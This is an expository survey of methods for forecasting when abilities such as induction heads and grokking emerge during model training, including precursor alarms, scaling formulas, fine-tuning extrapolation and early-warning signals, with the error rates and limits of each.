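Howe trained 30 two-layer transformers, differing only in their random seed, on an artificial language with repeated passages. Howe defined the event as the point at which repetition improved a model's predictions by at least 2 nats at two consecutive measurements. It came between steps 5,650 and 7,400.

The alarm went off when the previous-token score in the first layer reached 0.10. The alarms came in almost the same order as the events, with a rank correlation of 0.977. The median lead was 975 steps, or about 15% of the training time before the event.

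Training loss ranked the runs equally well (correlation 0.977). But even with the best threshold, chosen in hindsight, the median alarm came only 50 steps before the event, and in one run it came 25 steps after, so the loss was detecting the change as it happened. A slight improvement in copying before the main jump did not predict when the jump would come (correlation −0.03).

Howe then used 15 of the runs to set the width of the intervals and tested them on the other 15. The intervals were typically 300 steps wide and contained all 15 events. Without the precursor, a guess of step 6,525, the middle of the range, could have been wrong by up to 875 steps. The precursor therefore added information, although the runs did not differ much.

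The study also included 15 blocked runs, ten using the same language without repetition and five using one-layer models. The alarm did not go off in any of them.

### Blind tests and a trap

Before training any more models, Howe set the rule that the event would come 825 to 1,125 steps after the alarm. The rule held in all ten runs of a wider model with less repetition in its training data, and in nine of ten runs with a different artificial language. The six blocked runs that accompanied these tests produced no false alarms.

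Howe next designed a language to break the rule. The next token depended partly on the token before the current one, so a previous-token head was useful even without induction. In all ten blocked runs, the head formed anyway and the alarm went off, between steps 650 and 4,400.

The revised warning required both the previous-token signal and the slight early improvement in copying at the same measurement. Each signal raised false alarms on its own, but the combination raised none in ten blocked runs of either language. In the new language, it also put the ten successful runs in the right order, with a median lead of 1,900 steps.

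The combined rule raised no false alarms in the study's 33 blocked runs, but the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 9%. It would take 59 blocked runs without a false alarm to show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 5%.

The fixed gap between alarm and event turned out to depend on the training settings. Halving the learning rate made it 2.27 times as long, and halving the batch size made it 2.35 times as long. Looking back over 80 runs, Howe found a more stable pattern, in which the alarm typically came at 0.843 of the time to the event. The forecast is then

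event step = alarm step ÷ 0.843.

For an alarm at step 5,000, the predicted event is near step 5,930. Howe turned this estimate into an interval of 1.11 to 1.36 times the alarm step, or steps 5,550 to 6,800 in this example. In a third blind test, at a new learning rate, all five events fell within their intervals.

The new rule works across more changes in settings but is less precise. Its interval in this example is 1,250 steps wide, compared with 300 before. Across the 80 runs, the ratio ranged from 0.739 to 0.898, so the wait after an alarm at step 5,000 could be from about 570 to 1,770 steps. The single figure of 0.843 does not show this threefold difference. Howe does not know why the ratio has this value.

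### Does the result carry over to larger models?

Howe also found that the precursor came before the ability in public checkpoints of Pythia, OLMo and OLMo 2. In Pythia, the previous-token score had reached 0.37 after 1.07 billion tokens, when repetition improved predictions by only 0.02 nats. At the next checkpoint, after 2.1 billion tokens, the improvement was 9.7 nats.

This evidence supports the order of events but not the precision of the forecasts. Pythia includes models trained with different seeds, but their checkpoints at steps 512 and 1,000 are too far apart to show which model develops induction first.

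The forecasting tests come from one author and cover one ability in two-layer models. Howe recorded the rules in a public repository before each test, but not with an independent registry. Howe also knew from earlier research which part of the mechanism to watch. The main obstacle to wider use is that nobody knows this for most of the abilities that developers worry about.

### Predicting the date from the training settings

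Some forecasts need no measurements from the run at all. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, use only the batch size B (the number of texts in each training step) and the context length C (the number of tokens in each text). From models of 50 million to 7 billion parameters, they derived the formula

steps until induction heads form = 574,000 ÷ (B^0.37 × C^0.62).

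With a batch of 16 texts of 1,024 tokens each, this gives about step 2,800. Doubling the batch lowers that to about step 2,170, but by then the model has read 55% more text than it would have by step 2,800 with the smaller batch. Model size made no significant difference.

The predicted and observed times, measured in tokens, had a correlation of 0.986. This overstates the formula's precision, because the number of tokens per training step ranged from about 500 to 2 million. For Pythia's batches of 1,024 texts with 2,048 tokens each, the formula gives about step 390. Howe found almost no induction in Pythia at step 512, so the formula's prediction is somewhat early.

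It also predicts the same timing for every run with the same settings. This is a minor problem for induction heads, because they formed at similar times when Aoyama and colleagues repeated six of their configurations with three seeds each. It would be a much bigger problem for the tasks Baherwani and colleagues studied, which some Pythia models learned late and others never learned.

The formula can also predict a formation time for induction heads that never form. They did not form when the context was 16 tokens or shorter, or in artificial text where a repeated token was followed by the same token as before only 10% of the time. Aoyama and colleagues needed separate experiments to find these limits.

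### Bringing an ability forward by fine-tuning

Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, tried to predict when models that were still guessing would begin to do better than chance. Their method relies on fine-tuning, which is further training on examples of one task. A fine-tuned model starts to improve at a higher pretraining loss, meaning at an earlier and weaker stage, than a model that sees only a few examples in its prompt. The method has four steps:

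1. Take several checkpoints that still perform at chance on the task.
2. Fine-tune each one on different amounts of task data.
3. For each amount of data D, estimate E, the pretraining loss at which scores begin to rise, and fit the curve E = k(log D)^α + c.
4. Follow the curve down to the handful of examples that fit in a prompt, which gives the loss at which an ordinary model should begin to succeed.

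The researchers fitted the curve to checkpoints of a 3-billion-parameter model and checked it against models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. On all four tasks, the prediction was within 0.1 nats of the true value. They also left out the strongest checkpoints to measure how early the method could predict an ability. It worked with about a quarter of the compute needed for the ability on MMLU and GSM8K, and about half on two other tests, but failed with less.

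An error of 0.1 nats can correspond to a large difference in model size. In a forecast for the Llama 2 models, Snell and colleagues expected success on a hard programming test to begin at a loss 0.15 nats below that of the largest model. They estimated that reaching this loss would take a model of about 325 billion parameters, more than four times the size of the largest. They could not check the forecast because the series had no larger model.

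Later methods forecast further ahead. Van Adrichem and colleagues' hints allowed a forecast from a thousandth of the largest model's compute, but it predicted a score on one test rather than the point where improvement begins. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, a 2025 survey, describes a small network that learned to predict test scores from records of past experiments. In a standard evaluation, the network accounted for more than 95% of the variation in scores, but emergent abilities were harder to predict than others. Such evaluations also mix old and new results, which makes them easier than forecasting the next model's scores.

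Snell and colleagues do not know whether fine-tuning speeds up the formation of a mechanism or only brings out one that already exists. If the mechanism already exists, a fine-tuned model shows what the current model could do with a little help, which is a more urgent warning than a forecast about the next model.

### Loss on selected text

Aggregate loss hides an ability that affects few tokens, but measuring the loss on only those tokens shows the full drop.

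*Predicting LLM Reasoning Performance with Small Proxy Model* (2025) applies this idea to reasoning. It measures a small model's loss on solutions written by a stronger model, because a benchmark's reference answers can differ too much from the small model's training text to give a useful signal. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) combines ten ways of scoring each token with eight ways of weighting the tokens to get 80 measures of how closely a model's predictions follow an expert's solution.

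Both methods can detect progress in models that cannot yet solve the problems. But as with van Adrichem and colleagues' hints, a model may score well long before it gains the ability, or without ever gaining it. And if the loss on the chosen tokens stays high and then drops, as Wang and colleagues typically found, the drop shows when the change happened but gives little warning of it. Wang and colleagues have released the loss histories of a million tokens, so other researchers could check how often an earlier sign exists.

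### What repeated seeds add

The absence of an ability in one small model is weak evidence that larger models will lack it too. If 5% of runs at the smaller size acquire the ability, ten runs have a 40% chance of producing at least one success. Developers could treat that success as a warning that the ability is within reach, even though the average score is still close to zero.

Repeating runs with different seeds also keeps a forecaster from mistaking luck for a trend, which *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* identifies as a danger in plots with one run per size. But a few seeds give only a rough estimate of the success rate. If three runs out of ten succeed, the true rate could be anywhere from about 7% to 65%.

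The table compares the methods so far.

| Method | What forecasters must know beforehand | Cost | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known precursor | The mechanism and a part that forms early | Frequent measurements, and many small runs to set the rule | The part forms for another reason |
| Training settings | When the ability appeared under other settings | Almost nothing once the formula exists | It cannot tell seeds apart |
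| Fine-tuning | The task, with training examples | Fine-tuning many checkpoints on several amounts of data | The available models are too weak |
| Loss on selected text | The task, with good solutions | One pass over the solutions per checkpoint | The model can follow a solution but not find one |
| Repeated seeds | A test of the ability | A full training run for each seed | There are too few runs, or only small ones |

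### Warnings without a known mechanism

Most candidates for a more general signal, one that doesn't require understanding the mechanism first, come from research on grokking. *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation* (Truong, Truong and colleagues, 2026) tracks spectral entropy, which measures how evenly a network's internal activity is spread over the available directions. Unlike Nanda and colleagues' progress measures, it does not depend on the frequencies that the finished network used. Spectral entropy is 1 if the activity is spread evenly over all directions and 0 if it is all in one direction. Activity spread evenly over 16 of 128 directions gives 0.57.

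In ten small transformers that learned addition modulo 97, entropy fell before the network generalised, by an average of 1,020 steps. Truong and colleagues also fitted a formula for the remaining time:

steps left = 245,000 × (entropy − 0.609)^1.65.

At an entropy of 0.70, this predicts generalisation in about 4,700 steps. The 95% interval is roughly plus or minus 6,000 steps, so the network might generalise at once or after another 10,700 steps. The threshold of 0.609 comes from runs that had already generalised, and a different task needed a threshold of 0.655. In networks without attention, entropy fell but the networks never generalised, so the signal would have been a false alarm.

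Xu (2026), in *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry*, uses another general signal. Xu trains a model briefly on batch A and then batch B and, separately from the same starting weights, on B and then A. If the slope of the loss were the same everywhere, both orders would lead to the same weights. The further apart the two sets of weights end up, the more the slope varies. Xu takes five such measurements every 100 to 500 steps, which adds roughly 4–20% to training compute with batches of normal size.

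On a task of turning commands such as "jump twice" into actions, the signal rose before generalisation in 11 of the 12 runs that generalised. The warning came 800 to 112,000 steps ahead, but it was little help in predicting when a run would generalise. In two runs with the same settings, the warning came at step 1,500, but one run generalised at step 4,000 and the other at step 16,000.

The false-alarm rate is also unclear. Xu reports no false positives in six control runs, but this count shows only that the runs did not generalise, not that the signal stayed low. In Xu's earlier experiments on modular arithmetic, the signal grew 30- to 50-fold in runs that never generalised. The alarm goes off when the signal rises tenfold and reaches a minimum level, so some of those runs might have triggered it.

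Howe's attempt at a general signal shows why such checks matter. It seemed to give 34,200 steps of warning on a collection of grokking runs, but it raised false alarms in new runs. Howe found that it had mostly been detecting the experimental changes made to speed up or delay grokking. Another forecaster, which combined several measurements, gave 10,400 steps of warning under normal training but none when Howe altered how the weights grew. This change disrupted the measurements that had kept its false alarms low.

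### How researchers could look for new precursors

Among training runs that differ only in their random seed, some acquire an ability and others do not. Researchers could start by comparing the two groups to find internal measurements that differ before the ability appears. The local learning coefficient is one candidate, since it does not depend on a particular mechanism.

Such a search will also find coincidences. Suppose researchers have five successful runs and five failures. A measurement unrelated to success has a 1 in 126 chance of separating the two groups perfectly, in one direction or the other. If they try 1,000 such measurements, about eight will do so by luck. For each measurement that separates the groups, they would then have to fix the rule and test it on new runs.

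Early warning also requires choosing what to watch without hindsight. In Xu's study of models with about 1 billion active parameters, the outputs of every sampled induction head had become more varied by the first checkpoint at which the head counted as an induction head. But Xu chose those heads from the finished models. During training, nobody would know which heads to watch, and a head that begins to change might never become an induction head.

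The developer of a very large model also usually has only one run, with no blocked version for comparison. Howe suggests building a library of smaller blocked runs. But to block an ability, researchers must know which data or architectural feature it needs. For an ability such as deception, removing every relevant example from the training data may be impossible, and the removal could change much else about the model.

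Nobody can score a forecast of an ability that hasn't been named, because there is no defined event to check it against. Kangaslahti and colleagues' POLCA method groups examples that improve together, which could suggest abilities to test. But it finds a group only after the improvement has begun, so it couldn't provide a warning until the next training run.
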